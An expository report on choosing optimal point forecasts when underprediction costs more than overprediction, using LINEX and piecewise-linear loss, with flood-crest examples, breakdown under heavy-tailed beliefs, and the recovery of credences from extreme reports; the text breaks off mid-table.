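# Optimal forecasts when the loss from underprediction is extreme or unbounded

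## What is an optimal forecast when underprediction costs more than overprediction?

A point forecast is a single number given for a quantity not yet known, such as next year's inflation or the height a river will reach. The forecaster usually thinks a range of outcomes is possible, some more likely than others, and has to choose one number to report. In decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, the best choice depends on how much harm each possible error would do. If a forecast that is too low does more harm than one that is too high by the same amount, the best forecast is usually above the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

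Floods are a common example. A hydrologist forecasts the crest, the highest level the river will reach, and officials use it to decide whom to evacuate. In 1997 the US National Weather Service forecast a crest of 49 feet for the Red River at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and kept that forecast for weeks, according to the Associated Press' *Lessons from the flood* (2007). The river rose to 54.35 feet and forced most of the 60,000 people in Grand Forks and the neighboring town across the river to leave their homes. In its own survey, the National Weather Service estimated the damage around the two towns at $3.6 billion and urged better communication of how uncertain its forecasts are.

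Overprediction tends to do less harm than underprediction. On November 1, 2026, officials in Pagosa Springs, Colorado, told people in low-lying areas to leave at once because the San Juan River could crest as high as 19.71 feet (The Pagosa Springs Sun, *Urgent flood warning*, 2026). The river crested at 16.81 feet (The Pagosa Springs Sun, *San Juan River crests at 16.81 feet*, 2026). Some people probably left homes that would have stayed dry, which does some harm, but much less than staying in a home that floods.

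### Loss functions and the mean

Suppose a forecaster in a river town thinks the river will crest at 40 feet with probability 90%, or at 46 feet with probability 10% if ice jams the channel. Let $Y$ be the crest and $f$ the forecast. The error is $Y - f$, so a positive error is an underprediction, meaning the water rose higher than forecast.

A loss function measures how bad each forecast error is. The expected loss of a forecast is its average loss over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the optimal forecast $f^*$ is the one with the lowest expected loss.

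The most familiar loss function is squared error, $(Y - f)^2$. If the forecaster reports 40 feet, the loss is 0 with probability 90% and 36 with probability 10%, so the expected loss is 3.6. Reporting 43 feet gives 9. The lowest value, 3.24, comes at 40.6 feet, which is the mean of the forecaster's beliefs. This holds for any beliefs with a finite variance, because

$$E[(Y-f)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (E[Y]-f)^2.$$

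The choice of forecast does not affect the variance, and the second term is zero when $f$ equals the mean, so the mean is the optimal forecast here. Other loss functions can have different optimal forecasts. Under absolute error, $|Y-f|$, the optimal forecast is the median, which is 40 feet in this example.

"Best forecast" has no meaning until someone specifies the loss. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) illustrates this by simulating 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and scoring three forecasters. One knew the process that generated the prices and reported the true mean each day, another always predicted 5, and a "pessimist" always predicted 0.05. The informed forecaster had a much lower squared error than the other two. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the informed forecaster, 0.96 compared with 0.97, because the median minimizes expected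 absolute error and the informed forecaster reported the mean.

### LINEX loss

Squared error treats a crest 3 feet above the forecast exactly like a crest 3 feet below it. The economist Hal Varian proposed a lopsided alternative in 1975, for real estate assessment, and Arnold Zellner later developed its use in estimation and forecasting. It is called LINEX loss, short for "linear-exponential":

$$L = b\,[\exp(a(Y-f)) - a(Y-f) - 1], \qquad a > 0,\ b > 0.$$

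When the forecast is too low, the exponential term dominates and the loss climbs steeply. When it is too high, the exponential term dies away and the loss grows roughly in a straight line. A forecast that is exactly right has a loss of zero. With $a = 1$ per foot and $b = 1$, the losses are:

| Size of the error | Crest above the forecast | Crest below the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 foot | 0.72 | 0.37 |
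| 3 feet | 16.1 | 2.05 |
| 5 feet | 142 | 4.01 |

The asymmetry therefore grows with the error. The loss from underprediction is about twice the loss from overprediction when the error is one foot, and about 35 times when it is five feet. For errors small compared with $1/a$, the asymmetry nearly disappears and the loss is close to $\tfrac{1}{2}ba^2(Y-f)^2$, a multiple of squared error.

Statisticians use floods to explain LINEX loss. Claeskens and Hjort (2026), in *Focused Information Criteria*, give high water levels as an example of a quantity for which a low estimate may be the worse mistake. *Bayesian Estimation of Quantiles for the Purpose of Flood Prevention* (1998) applied LINEX loss to the height of a dike. This report follows the convention of Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, where a positive $a$ means that underprediction is the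 worse error. Many authors, including Zellner, define the error as forecast minus outcome, so their parameter has the opposite sign.

Finding the optimal forecast takes three steps. The expected loss is

$$E[L] = b\,\big[e^{-af}\,E[e^{aY}] - a(E[Y]-f) - 1\big].$$

Differentiate with respect to $f$ and set the result to zero:

$$b\,\big[-a\,e^{-af}\,E[e^{aY}] + a\big] = 0.$$

Then $e^{af} = E[e^{aY}]$, and taking logarithms gives

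$$f^* = \frac{1}{a}\ln E[\exp(aY)].$$

The second derivative is positive, so this is the minimum and the only one, provided that $E[\exp(aY)]$ is finite.

The formula exponentiates each possible crest, averages the results using the forecaster's probabilities, and converts the average back into feet. High crests therefore have far more influence than they do in an ordinary average. For the invented town, with $a = 1$ per foot, the formula gives 43.7 feet, compared with a mean of 40.6. The expected loss is 3.1 at this forecast and 21.6 at the mean. The forecaster knows the river will not crest at 43.7 feet, because it can crest only at 40 or 46. The optimal forecast need not be a possible crest, since it is a compromise between predicting too low and predicting too high.

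The optimal forecast $f^*$ lies above the mean whenever there is uncertainty. Cressie (2022), in *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment*, derives this from Jensen's inequality, the theorem that the average of a convex function exceeds the function of the average. The forecaster can calculate $f^*$ even when the distribution has no simple formula. Dixit, Holan and Wikle (2024), in *Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data*, compute it from random draws. A hydrologist with a thousand simulated crests could do the same by averaging the values of $\exp(aY)$, taking the logarithm and dividing by $a$.

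### The normal case

If the forecaster's beliefs follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then $E[\exp(aY)] = \exp(a\mu + a^2\sigma^2/2)$ and the optimal forecast becomes

$$f^* = \mu + \frac{a}{2}\sigma^2.$$

Suppose the forecaster in the river town now expects a crest of 40 feet with a standard deviation of 2 feet, so the variance is 4. With $a = 1$ per foot, the best report is 42 feet. If the levee protects the town up to 41 feet, officials would order an evacuation after a report of 42 feet but not after a report of 40. The expected loss is $2b$ if the forecaster reports 42 feet and $6.4b$ if the forecaster reports the mean.

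The optimal margin above the mean depends on uncertainty as well as on the loss function. The best report is 44.5 feet when the standard deviation is 3 feet, and 40.5 feet when it is 1 foot. So as the flood approaches and the forecaster becomes more certain, the best report falls even if the expected crest doesn't change. Christoffersen and Diebold found that in calm periods a constant adjustment can do worse than none. In the flood example, if the forecaster keeps the 2-foot margin when the standard deviation has shrunk to half a foot, the expected loss is about $1.15b$, against $0.13b$ for reporting the mean.

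A forecaster who follows the formula will deliberately overpredict on average. Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, used this point to challenge economists' habit of treating any average error as a sign of irrationality. Forecasters in one survey had mostly predicted too little inflation and too much growth. Zellner argued that the errors alone could not show whether those forecasters had reasoned badly or had considered one kind of mistake worse than the other. An observer can work backward from the forecasts and estimate $a$ as twice the average overprediction divided by the variance, which for the river is $2 \times 2 / 4 = 1$ per foot. This estimate is reliable only if the loss is LINEX and the forecaster's beliefs are normal.

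### What *a* and *b* do

The parameter $b$ does not appear in the formula for $f^*$. It multiplies the expected loss of every possible report by the same factor, so the report with the lowest expected loss stays the same. The forecaster should report 42 feet whether $b$ is 1 or 1,000. Dixit and colleagues also observe that the scale parameter has no effect on asymmetry.

Higher stakes change the optimal forecast only if they change the ratio between the two costs. Suppose the town grows to a thousand times its size, so that a flood nobody prepared for does a thousand times the damage and a needless evacuation also costs a thousand times as much. The optimal forecast stays the same, but it would change if the damage grew and the cost of evacuating did not.

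Suppose each foot of underprediction costs $u$ and each foot of overprediction costs $o$. The optimal forecast is then the level that the forecaster thinks the crest will stay below with probability $u/(u+o)$. This probability depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 97% both when $u$ and $o$ are 97 and 3 and when they are 97,000 and 3,000, but it rises to 99.997% when they are 97,000 and 3.

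There is a catch, which is that $b$ drops out only because it is the same number for every outcome and every report. Gneiting gives the general condition for the mean to be optimal whatever the forecaster believes. Under mild technical assumptions, the loss must have the form $\phi(Y) - \phi(f) - \phi'(f)(Y-f)$ for some convex function $\phi$. Choose $\phi(y) = \exp(ay)$ and that expression becomes

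$$\exp(af)\,[\exp(a(Y-f)) - a(Y-f) - 1].$$

This is LINEX loss with $\exp(af)$ in place of $b$. For any given report, the penalty is as lopsided against underprediction as before, but a higher report now also scales up every loss, which lowers the optimal forecast to the mean. A lopsided penalty is therefore not enough to justify a forecast above the mean, because the optimal forecast also depends on how losses compare across reports.

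The parameter $a$ shifts the forecast by setting how fast the penalty for underprediction grows. Its size can only be interpreted with a unit. The exponent $a(Y-f)$ must be a pure number, so if $Y$ is in feet, $a$ is "per foot", and 1 per foot is the same as 3.28 per meter. An analyst who converted the river data to meters but left $a$ at 1 would add about 0.6 feet to the mean instead of 2. The product $a\sigma$, which compares the steepness of the penalty with the width of the forecaster's uncertainty, can be called large or small without a unit.

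Dixit and colleagues know of no general recommendation for choosing $a$. Cressie bases a rough calculation on a remark by the head of the Insurance Council of Australia that typically 3% of the money spent on disasters such as floods goes to prevention and 97% to cleaning up. Cressie chooses $a$ so that the LINEX forecast equals the 97% point of the normal distribution, which lies 1.88 standard deviations above the mean. This requires $a = 3.76/\sigma$. For the invented river, $a$ is 1.88 per foot and the forecast is 43.8 feet.

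The calculation yields a usable number, but a forecaster who becomes less certain gets a smaller $a$ even though the cost of flooding hasn't changed. Shares of past spending are also, at best, a rough guide to what the next foot of error would cost.

### Four meanings of "unbounded"

People who call a loss "extreme" or "unbounded" can mean any of four things, and the consequences for the forecast differ.

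1. *A loss with no ceiling.* Larger errors always bring larger losses, without limit. Squared error and LINEX loss both have this property, and the forecasts above were still ordinary numbers of feet.
2. *An asymmetry parameter that goes to infinity.* At any particular value of $a$, each error has a finite loss. What changes is the loss function itself, as $a$ takes larger and larger values, and the question is where $f^*$ goes along the way.
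3. *An expected loss that is infinite at every report.* Each outcome has a finite loss, but the probabilities of very high crests shrink too slowly to offset the growth of the exponential, so the average is infinite whatever the forecaster says. No report is then better than any other by this standard. Cressie makes a well-defined expected loss a condition of using the method at all, and Gneiting notes that an optimal forecast need not exist.
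4. *One outcome given infinite loss.* Someone assigns an infinite loss to a particular event, such as the destruction of the town. This takes no unusual distribution. Two possible outcomes are enough, if one of them carries the infinite loss and has any probability above zero.

The asymmetry parameter $a$ in LINEX loss can grow without limit even when expected loss is finite for every value of $a$. This is the case, for example, if the forecaster is sure that a river cannot rise above 60 feet.

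## What happens to the forecast as the penalty for underprediction grows without limit?

Raising $a$ raises the LINEX forecast, provided the forecaster is uncertain, because $\exp(f^*)$ is the power mean of $\exp(Y)$ of order $a$, a kind of average that increases with its order. How far the forecast rises depends on the upper tail of the forecaster's beliefs, meaning the probabilities of the highest crests. If the forecaster thinks the river could reach 60 feet but no higher, the forecast approaches 60 as $a$ grows. If the forecaster thinks there is no maximum, the forecast may rise without limit, or there may be a value of $a$ beyond which no forecast is optimal.

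### Beliefs with a highest possible outcome

Let $M$ be the upper endpoint, the highest value of $Y$ that the forecaster's beliefs do not rule out. No crest exceeds $M$, so the average of $\exp(aY)$ is at most $\exp(aM)$, and $f^*$ is at most $M$. To see that $f^*$ also gets close to $M$, pick a level slightly lower, $M - \varepsilon$, and let $q$ be the probability that the crest is above it. Those crests alone contribute at least $q\exp(a(M-\varepsilon))$ to the average. Taking logarithms and dividing by $a$ gives

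$$M - \varepsilon + \frac{\ln q}{a} \;\le\; f^* \;\le\; M.$$

Since $q$ is positive and does not depend on $a$, the term $(\ln q)/a$ goes to zero as $a$ grows. This holds for every $\varepsilon > 0$, so $f^*$ tends to $M$.

The size of $q$ affects only how fast this happens. Take the invented town, where the crest is 40 feet with probability 90% and 46 feet with probability 10%. Suppose the forecaster learns of a dam upstream and adds a one-in-a-million chance that it fails and sends a crest of 60 feet. The mean rises by 0.00002 feet. The optimal forecasts, in feet, are:

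| $a$, per foot | Without the dam | With the dam |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40.79 | 40.79 |
| 1 | 43.72 | 46.27 |
| 10 | 45.77 | 58.62 |
| 100 | 45.98 | 59.86 |

At $a = 0.1$ the dam does not visibly change the forecast. At $a = 1$ it raises the forecast by two and a half feet, and at $a = 10$ the forecast depends almost entirely on the crest that follows a dam failure.

A yes/no event is the simplest quantity with an upper endpoint. Let $Y$ be 1 if the levee fails and 0 if it holds, and let $p$ be the forecaster's credence in failure, the probability the forecaster actually assigns to it. The mean is $p$, and the LINEX forecast is

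$$f^* = \frac{1}{a}\ln\big(1 - p + p\,e^{a}\big).$$

| Credence $p$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 10$ | $a = 100$ | $a = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0017 | 0.314 | 0.931 | 0.993 |
| 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.540 | 0.954 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.620 | 0.931 | 0.993 | 0.999 |

At $a = 1$, a forecaster who thinks the probability of failure is $p = 0.5$ reports a number about 360 times as high as one who thinks it is $p = 0.001$. At $a = 1{,}000$, their reports differ by only 0.006. Someone who knew $a$ exactly could still calculate $p$ from either report.

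When $a$ is large, $p\,e^a$ is so much bigger than $1-p$ that the formula simplifies to

$$f^* \approx 1 + \frac{\ln p}{a}.$$

For an event with probability $p$, the report falls short of 1 by $\ln(1/p)/a$. The numerator is 0.7 for an even chance, 6.9 for one in a thousand and 13.8 for one in a million. Making the event a thousand times less likely adds only 6.9 to the numerator, which a moderate increase in $a$ can offset. The report is exactly one half when $a = 2\ln((1-p)/p)$, which is 9.2 for a probability of 1%, 13.8 for one in a thousand and 27.6 for one in a million.

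A forecaster who ignores the asymmetry pays heavily for it. Substituting $f^*$ into the expected loss gives a minimum of

$$ab\,(f^* - E[Y]),$$

which grows only about in proportion to $a$ when $Y$ has an upper endpoint. With $p = 0.001$ and $a = 100$, the minimum is $93b$. Reporting the mean, 0.001, has an expected loss of about $2 \times 10^{40}\,b$. Reporting 1 without any calculation has an expected loss of $99b$, so a forecaster who simply names the worst outcome does nearly as well as one who works out the formula.

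### How improbability lowers the forecast

The approximation $1 + (\ln p)/a$ equals the worst outcome minus an amount that grows as that outcome becomes less probable. A similar expression exists for any probability distribution over outcomes, and it explains why the limits differ.

It comes from control engineering, the design of rules for steering a system under uncertainty. Moehle (2021), in *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control*, studies problems such as when to charge a battery that has to power an unpredictable load. Moehle measures the risk of an uncertain cost with the same formula as $f^*$, putting cost in place of the crest, and relates it to a function called the rate function:

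$$\rho(z) = \sup_y \big[\,yz - \ln E[\exp(yY)]\,\big].$$

Here "sup" means the highest value that the bracket reaches or approaches. The rate function is zero at the mean and never negative. Moehle describes it as a smoothed version of the negative log-likelihood, so it roughly measures how implausible the level $z$ is.

The same operation that turns $\ln E[\exp(yY)]$ into $\rho$ also turns $\rho$ back into $\ln E[\exp(yY)]$. Setting $y = a$ and dividing by $a$ gives

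$$f^* = \sup_z \left[\, z - \frac{\rho(z)}{a} \,\right].$$

Raising the level $z$ increases both the first term and the deduction for implausibility. As $a$ grows, the deduction at any given level shrinks toward zero, so the level that maximizes the difference moves up into the tail. It cannot exceed $M$, because $\rho$ is infinite above $M$. For the yes/no event, $\rho(1) = \ln(1/p)$, which gives the approximation above.

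When beliefs have no upper endpoint, whether a best level exists depends on how quickly $\rho$ rises. There is one for every $a$ if $\rho$ rises faster and faster, but there may not be if $\rho$ rises at a steady rate or not at all.

### Normal beliefs

A normal distribution has no highest value, so the forecast, $\mu + a\sigma^2/2$, grows without limit as $a$ increases. The mean term stays fixed, so the variance term eventually makes up almost all of the forecast.

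Compare the river in the town, with an expected crest of 40 feet and a standard deviation of 2 feet, with a less predictable river whose expected crest is 30 feet and whose standard deviation is 3 feet. The optimal forecasts, in feet, are:

| $a$, per foot | Mean 40, standard deviation 2 | Mean 30, standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 34.5 |
| 4 | 48 | 48 |
| 10 | 60 | 75 |
| 100 | 240 | 480 |

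When $a$ exceeds 4, the river with the lower expected crest has the higher forecast. As $a$ grows, the ratio of the two forecasts approaches 9/4, the ratio of the variances, whatever the means are.

The larger figures are absurd as river heights because a hydrologist usually chooses a normal distribution for its fit to ordinary crests. At $a = 10$ the forecast for the town is ten standard deviations above the mean, and the normal distribution gives a crest at least that high a probability of about 8 in $10^{24}$. No record of past floods could confirm or refute a probability that small, so the forecast depends on a part of the distribution for which the hydrologist has no evidence.

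The exponential weights show which crests the forecast depends on. In QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, an online lecture on a 1999 paper by the economists Lars Hansen, Thomas Sargent and Thomas Tallarini, these weights turn a normal distribution into another with the same variance and a shifted mean. The formula gives a forecast halfway between the two means. For the town's river at $a = 10$, the original mean is 40 feet and the shifted mean is 80, so the forecast is 60. Christoffersen and Diebold make the same connection, noting that people in these economic models predict with distorted probabilities, so their predictions differ from the mean.

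### Exponential tails and the breakdown value

Suppose instead that the forecaster believes the crest will be 38 feet plus an uncertain excess $X$, which follows an exponential distribution with rate $\lambda = 0.5$ per foot. The probability that the excess is greater than $x$ is $\exp(-\lambda x)$, so it falls by the same proportion with every extra foot. These beliefs have a mean of 40 feet and a standard deviation of 2 feet, the same as the normal beliefs for the town.

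The average that the forecaster needs is

$$E[\exp(aX)] = \int_0^\infty \lambda\, e^{-(\lambda - a)x}\,dx = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda - a} \quad \text{if } a < \lambda.$$

If $a$ is $\lambda$ or more, the exponent no longer makes the integrand shrink, and the integral is infinite. Below $\lambda$, the optimal forecast of the excess is

$$\frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{\lambda}{\lambda - a},$$

and adding 38 feet gives the forecast of the crest:

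| $a$, per foot | Exponential beliefs | Normal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40.2 | 40.2 |
| 0.25 | 40.8 | 40.5 |
| 0.4 | 42.0 | 40.8 |
| 0.49 | 46.0 | 41.0 |
| 0.499 | 50.5 | 41.0 |
| 0.5 | none | 41.0 |
| 1 | none | 42.0 |

At $a = 1$, a forecaster with normal beliefs should report 42 feet, but a forecaster with exponential beliefs has no optimal report, even though the two agree on the mean and the standard deviation. For the exponential distribution, the rate function $\rho$ rises by almost $\lambda$ per foot at great heights, so the deduction rises by almost $\lambda/a$ per foot. Once $a$ reaches $\lambda$, each extra foot adds more to the balance than the deduction removes, so no level is best.

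Once $a$ reaches $\lambda$, every finite report has an infinite expected loss, so none is optimal. The formula for the optimal report goes to infinity at $a = \lambda$, but this does not mean that the forecaster should report infinity. Just below $\lambda$, an optimal report exists. It rises slowly as $a$ approaches $\lambda$, by about 4.6 feet each time the gap between them shrinks to a tenth of its size.

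Control engineers call this "breakdown". Whittle (1981), in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, generalized earlier work by Jacobson by replacing the usual goal of minimizing expected cost with a criterion that includes a parameter for risk aversion. In the exponential form of this criterion, the parameter has the same role as $a$. Moehle notes that the best achievable risk may be finite at one value of the parameter and infinite at a larger one, and calls this "neurotic breakdown". It can happen even if every cost is finite. The opposite case, in which a controller is so optimistic that the value goes to minus infinity, is "euphoric breakdown". Arapostathis and Biswas (2019), in *Risk-sensitive control for a class of diffusions with jumps*, use the term "breakdown" alone and stress the importance of finding the range of the parameter in which it does not occur.

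Economists also used the psychological vocabulary. Christoffersen and Diebold link LINEX forecasting to a 1993 manuscript by Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini titled *Pessimism, neurosis, and feelings about risk in general equilibrium*. Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini's 1999 model also has a limit. In QuantEcon's presentation, one of its central formulas has no real solution if the consumer is too risk-averse.

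Breakdown can occur even with normal beliefs if the forecaster predicts something other than the height of the river. Stanford's course slides *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator* cover systems with normal disturbances and costs that grow with the square of the disturbance. If the disturbance has mean zero and variance $s^2$, and the cost is $\tfrac{1}{2}P$ times its square, the exponential average is finite only when the risk-aversion parameter $\gamma$ is below $1/(Ps^2)$. The probability density of a large disturbance $z$ falls like $\exp(-z^2/2s^2)$, while its weight in the average grows like $\exp(\gamma P z^2/2)$. Both exponents are proportional to $z^2$, so the average is finite only if the density falls faster than the weight grows.

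Suppose the river does no damage if it crests at or below 40 feet, and above that does damage, in millions of dollars, equal to half the square of the excess in feet. If the hydrologist's beliefs about the crest are normal with a standard deviation of 2 feet, the expected damage is $1 million. The LINEX forecast of the damage is $1.4 million when $a$ is 0.1 per million dollars, $2.4 million at 0.2 and $4.6 million at 0.24. At 0.25 there is no optimal forecast of the damage, although the same beliefs give an optimal forecast of the river's height at every $a$.

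A controller can make bad outcomes less likely by accepting a higher average cost. In an example from Stanford, increasing the risk-aversion parameter from 0 to 2 leads to a control rule that raises the average cost from 0.320 to 0.386 and lowers the standard deviation from 0.387 to 0.348. A forecaster cannot make the river less variable by reporting a higher crest, so the breakdown value depends entirely on the forecaster's beliefs.

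### Heavy tails

A forecaster whose beliefs follow an exponential distribution can avoid breakdown by using a small enough $a$. If the distribution instead has a heavy tail, where the probabilities of extreme values fall more slowly than exponentially, breakdown occurs for every positive $a$.

This follows from an inequality in Stanford's *Risk Averse Control*, another set of course slides. Pick any level $y$. The quantity $\exp(a(Y-y))$ is at least 1 whenever the crest reaches $y$, and it is positive otherwise, so its average is at least the probability of reaching $y$. By the definition of $f^*$, that average equals $\exp(a(f^*-y))$. Therefore

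$$P(Y \ge y) \le e^{-a(y - f^*)}.$$

$f^*$ is finite for some positive $a$ only if the probability of reaching $y$ falls at least exponentially as $y$ rises. A heavy tail, by definition, falls more slowly, so $f^*$ is not finite for any positive $a$ and every report has an infinite expected loss. Heavy-tailed distributions include the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the quantity is normal, and power laws, in which the probability of exceeding $y$ falls like $y^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 0$.

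The trouble may come only from very high crests. Suppose the excess over 38 feet is lognormal, again with a mean of 2 feet and a standard deviation of 2 feet. With $a = 0.25$ per foot, half the breakdown value for the exponential beliefs, the contribution of each height to the average (the probability density times the exponential weight) is:

| Height above 38 feet | Exponential beliefs | Lognormal beliefs |
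|---|---|---|
| 10 feet | 0.041 | 0.037 |
| 20 feet | 0.0034 | 0.023 |
| 50 feet | 0.0000019 | 0.27 |
| 100 feet | $7 \times 10^{-12}$ | 718 |

At 10 feet the two sets of beliefs look almost the same. Above that height, the lognormal contribution falls at first, then grows without limit. A smaller $a$ would move the turning point to a greater height but not remove it.

Checking the mean and variance will not reveal the problem, because a lognormal variable has finite moments of every order. For small $a$, the Stanford slides approximate the exponential risk measure by the mean plus $a/2$ times the variance. Applied to the lognormal river at $a = 0.25$, this approximation gives a reasonable 40.5 feet, although no optimal forecast exists. In the slides' route-planning example, the time or cost of each leg is lognormal, and the planner minimizes the mean plus a multiple of the variance. As the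 multiple increases, the best route changes from one with mean 30 and variance 400 to one with mean 35 and variance 100, and then to one with mean 40 and variance 25. The exponential measure could not rank these routes, because each would have infinite risk.

Simulation can also hide the problem. A hydrologist who draws a thousand crests from the lognormal beliefs and averages $\exp(aY)$ always gets a finite answer, because any finite sample has a highest crest. With $n$ draws, the resulting forecast is at least the highest draw minus $(\ln n)/a$. If the highest draw is at the level that one crest in $n$ exceeds on average, this minimum at $a = 1$ is about 50 feet with a thousand draws, 98 feet with a million and 226 feet with a billion. The hydrologist might mistake any of these for the optimal forecast, although each depends mostly on the number of draws.

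The forecaster doesn't have to believe in the heavy tail for this to happen. Suppose the forecaster gives probability $1-\varepsilon$ to a model with normal crests and probability $\varepsilon$ to a model with lognormal ones. The overall average is

$$E[\exp(aY)] = (1-\varepsilon)\,E_{\text{normal}}[\exp(aY)] + \varepsilon\,E_{\text{lognormal}}[\exp(aY)].$$

The second term is infinite whether $\varepsilon$ is one half or one in a trillion, so the total is infinite too. An optimal forecast exists only if the forecaster gives exactly zero probability to every heavy-tailed model or has some reason to cut off the tail. Either would be hard to justify from a century or so of measurements of a river. The economist Martin Weitzman based a well-known argument about climate policy on a similar problem with infinite expectations.

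Mixing in a model with an exponential tail is less drastic, but it can still eliminate the optimal forecast. Suppose the forecaster gives a one-in-a-million chance to the exponential model with $\lambda = 0.5$ and the rest to the normal model for the town's river. At $a = 0.4999$ the optimal forecast is 41.00 feet, the same to the nearest hundredth of a foot as without the exponential model. At $a = 0.5$ there is no optimal forecast. A forecaster who raised $a$ in small steps would probably see nothing unusual in the forecasts until the optimum disappeared.

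### One outcome with an infinite loss

So far every error has had a finite loss. Now suppose someone says that failing to warn of the levee's collapse would be infinitely bad. The loss is then infinite if the levee fails after the forecaster has reported any probability below 1, and finite otherwise.

The expected loss of any report below 1 is then at least $p$ times infinity, which is infinite for every $p$ above zero. The expected loss of reporting 1 is finite. So the forecaster should report 1, without needing a formula or knowing anything about $p$ except that it isn't zero. If $p$ is exactly zero, the usual convention is that zero times infinity is zero, and the optimal report drops to 0. Here are the reports next to those for LINEX loss:

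| Credence $p$ | LINEX, $a = 10$ | LINEX, $a = 1{,}000$ | Infinite loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One in a trillion | 0.000000002 | 0.972 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.314 | 0.993 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 1 |

For any fixed $a$, the LINEX report falls smoothly to 0 as the event's probability $p$ goes to zero, whereas the infinite-loss report stays at 1 for every positive $p$ and drops to 0 only at $p = 0$. If $p$ is instead held fixed at a positive value while $a$ goes to infinity, the LINEX report goes to 1, so the order of the two limits matters. If both change together, the report can tend to any value in between. For example, it tends to one half if $p$ shrinks in proportion to $\exp(-a/2)$. Treating the stakes as infinite from the start means taking the limit in $a$ first, after which evidence that the event is unlikely can't lower the report unless it brings the probability to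 zero.

The result also requires that the forecaster can avoid the infinite loss. If the levee's collapse is infinitely bad whatever the forecaster reported, every report has the same infinite expected loss, so expected loss can't guide the choice, as under a heavy tail. The same happens if a false alarm also carries an infinite loss and the forecaster gives some probability to the levee holding, because a report of 1 risks the infinite loss from a false alarm and any lower report risks the infinite loss from underprediction.

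### Comparison with piecewise-linear loss

None of these breakdowns follows from asymmetry alone. Under piecewise-linear loss, with fixed costs per foot of $u$ for underprediction and $o$ for overprediction, the optimal forecast is the level that the crest stays below with probability $u/(u+o)$. Christoffersen and Diebold point out that a forecaster can read this level off the cumulative probability curve for beliefs of any shape. As the ratio $u/o$ grows, the report tends to $M$ if there is an upper endpoint and rises without limit if there isn't. But it is finite at every finite ratio, even for a heavy tail. For the three sets of beliefs with a mean of 40 feet and a standard deviation of 2 feet, the reports in feet are:

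| Cost ratio $u/o$ | Normal | Exponential | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 47.8 |
| 999 | 46.2 | 51.8 | 56.5 |
| 999,999 | 49.5 | 65.6 | 112 |
| About 1 billion | 52.0 | 79.4 | 247 |

At a penalty ratio of a billion to one, the lognormal report is 247 feet. That height is implausible but still optimal, and it means the forecaster thinks the river has a one-in-a-billion chance of going higher.

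Under piecewise-linear loss, raising the forecast by a foot reduces the loss by at most $u$, however high the river rises, so a crest with a one-in-a-trillion chance adds at most a trillionth of $u$ to the expected reduction. Under LINEX loss, the reduction grows exponentially with the height of the crest, so crests of tiny probability can add more to the expected reduction than all the others combined.

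When the outcome has an upper endpoint, the optimal forecast often reaches it sooner under piecewise-linear loss than under LINEX loss. For a yes/no event with a credence of 0.001, the piecewise-linear report is 0 until the penalty rate for underprediction passes 999 times the rate for overprediction, then jumps to 1. LINEX loss has no single ratio of this kind, but we can compare the loss from reporting 0 when the event happens with the loss from reporting 1 when it doesn't. At $a = 10$ that ratio is about 2,400, and the LINEX report is only 0.314. At $a = 100$ the ratio is about $3 \times 10^{41}$, and the report is still 0.931. The LINEX report stays below 1 because a near miss produces a much smaller loss than a complete one. If the event happens after a report of 0.931, the loss is about $992b$, compared with more than $10^{43}\,b$ after a report of 0.

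## In what sense does the extreme forecast carry no information?

When $a$ is large, forecasters with very different credences in a levee failure report almost the same figure. It is tempting to conclude that such figures carry no information about probability. For any finite $a$ that is wrong. The formula for the yes/no event has an inverse,

$$p = \frac{e^{af}-1}{e^{a}-1},$$

so a reader who knows $a$ can work back from the report to the credence. With $a = 10$, a report of 0.314 gives $p = 0.001$. With $a = 1{,}000$, a report of 0.9931 gives the same credence to within about 1%.

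The reader needs enough digits in the report to infer the credence. Near the ceiling, $p$ is roughly $\exp(-a(1-f))$, so an error of $\delta$ in the report multiplies the inferred credence by $\exp(a\delta)$. To infer the credence to within 10%, the reader needs a report accurate to about 0.001 when $a = 100$ and to about 0.0001 when $a = 1{,}000$. Each tenfold increase in $a$ requires one more decimal place. A computer can easily supply these digits, but most people give fewer in a public forecast.

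### Rounding

Suppose the forecaster rounds the report to a whole percentage point. Near the ceiling, one point covers a factor of $\exp(a/100)$ in the credence. This is about 1.1 when $a = 10$, 2.7 when $a = 100$ and 22,000 when $a = 1{,}000$. The credences that fit each rounded report are:

| Rounded report | $a = 10$ | $a = 100$ | $a = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 58% to 64% | 0.4% to 1.1% | $10^{-22}$% to $3 \times 10^{-18}$% |
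| 99% | 86% to 95% | 22% to 61% | 0.00003% to 0.7% |
| 100% | 95% to 100% | 61% to 100% | 0.7% to 100% |

At $a = 1{,}000$, a forecaster who thinks the levee has a 1% chance of failing and one who is certain it will fail both report 100%.

A moderate asymmetry instead spreads small probabilities apart. At $a = 10$, credences of one in 1,000, one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 become LINEX reports of 31%, 12% and 2%. Rounded to whole percentage points, the credences themselves would all be 0%. The reports converge towards 100% only as $a$ rises further.

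Rounding reduces accuracy even for ordinary probabilities. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to match common verbal expressions of likelihood and found that the rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate.

### An undisclosed asymmetry

A reader with every digit still can't invert the report without knowing $a$. Suppose the forecaster reports 0.93 and doesn't disclose the loss function. The credence could be any of these:

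| $a$ | Credence that leads to a report of 0.93 |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 93% |
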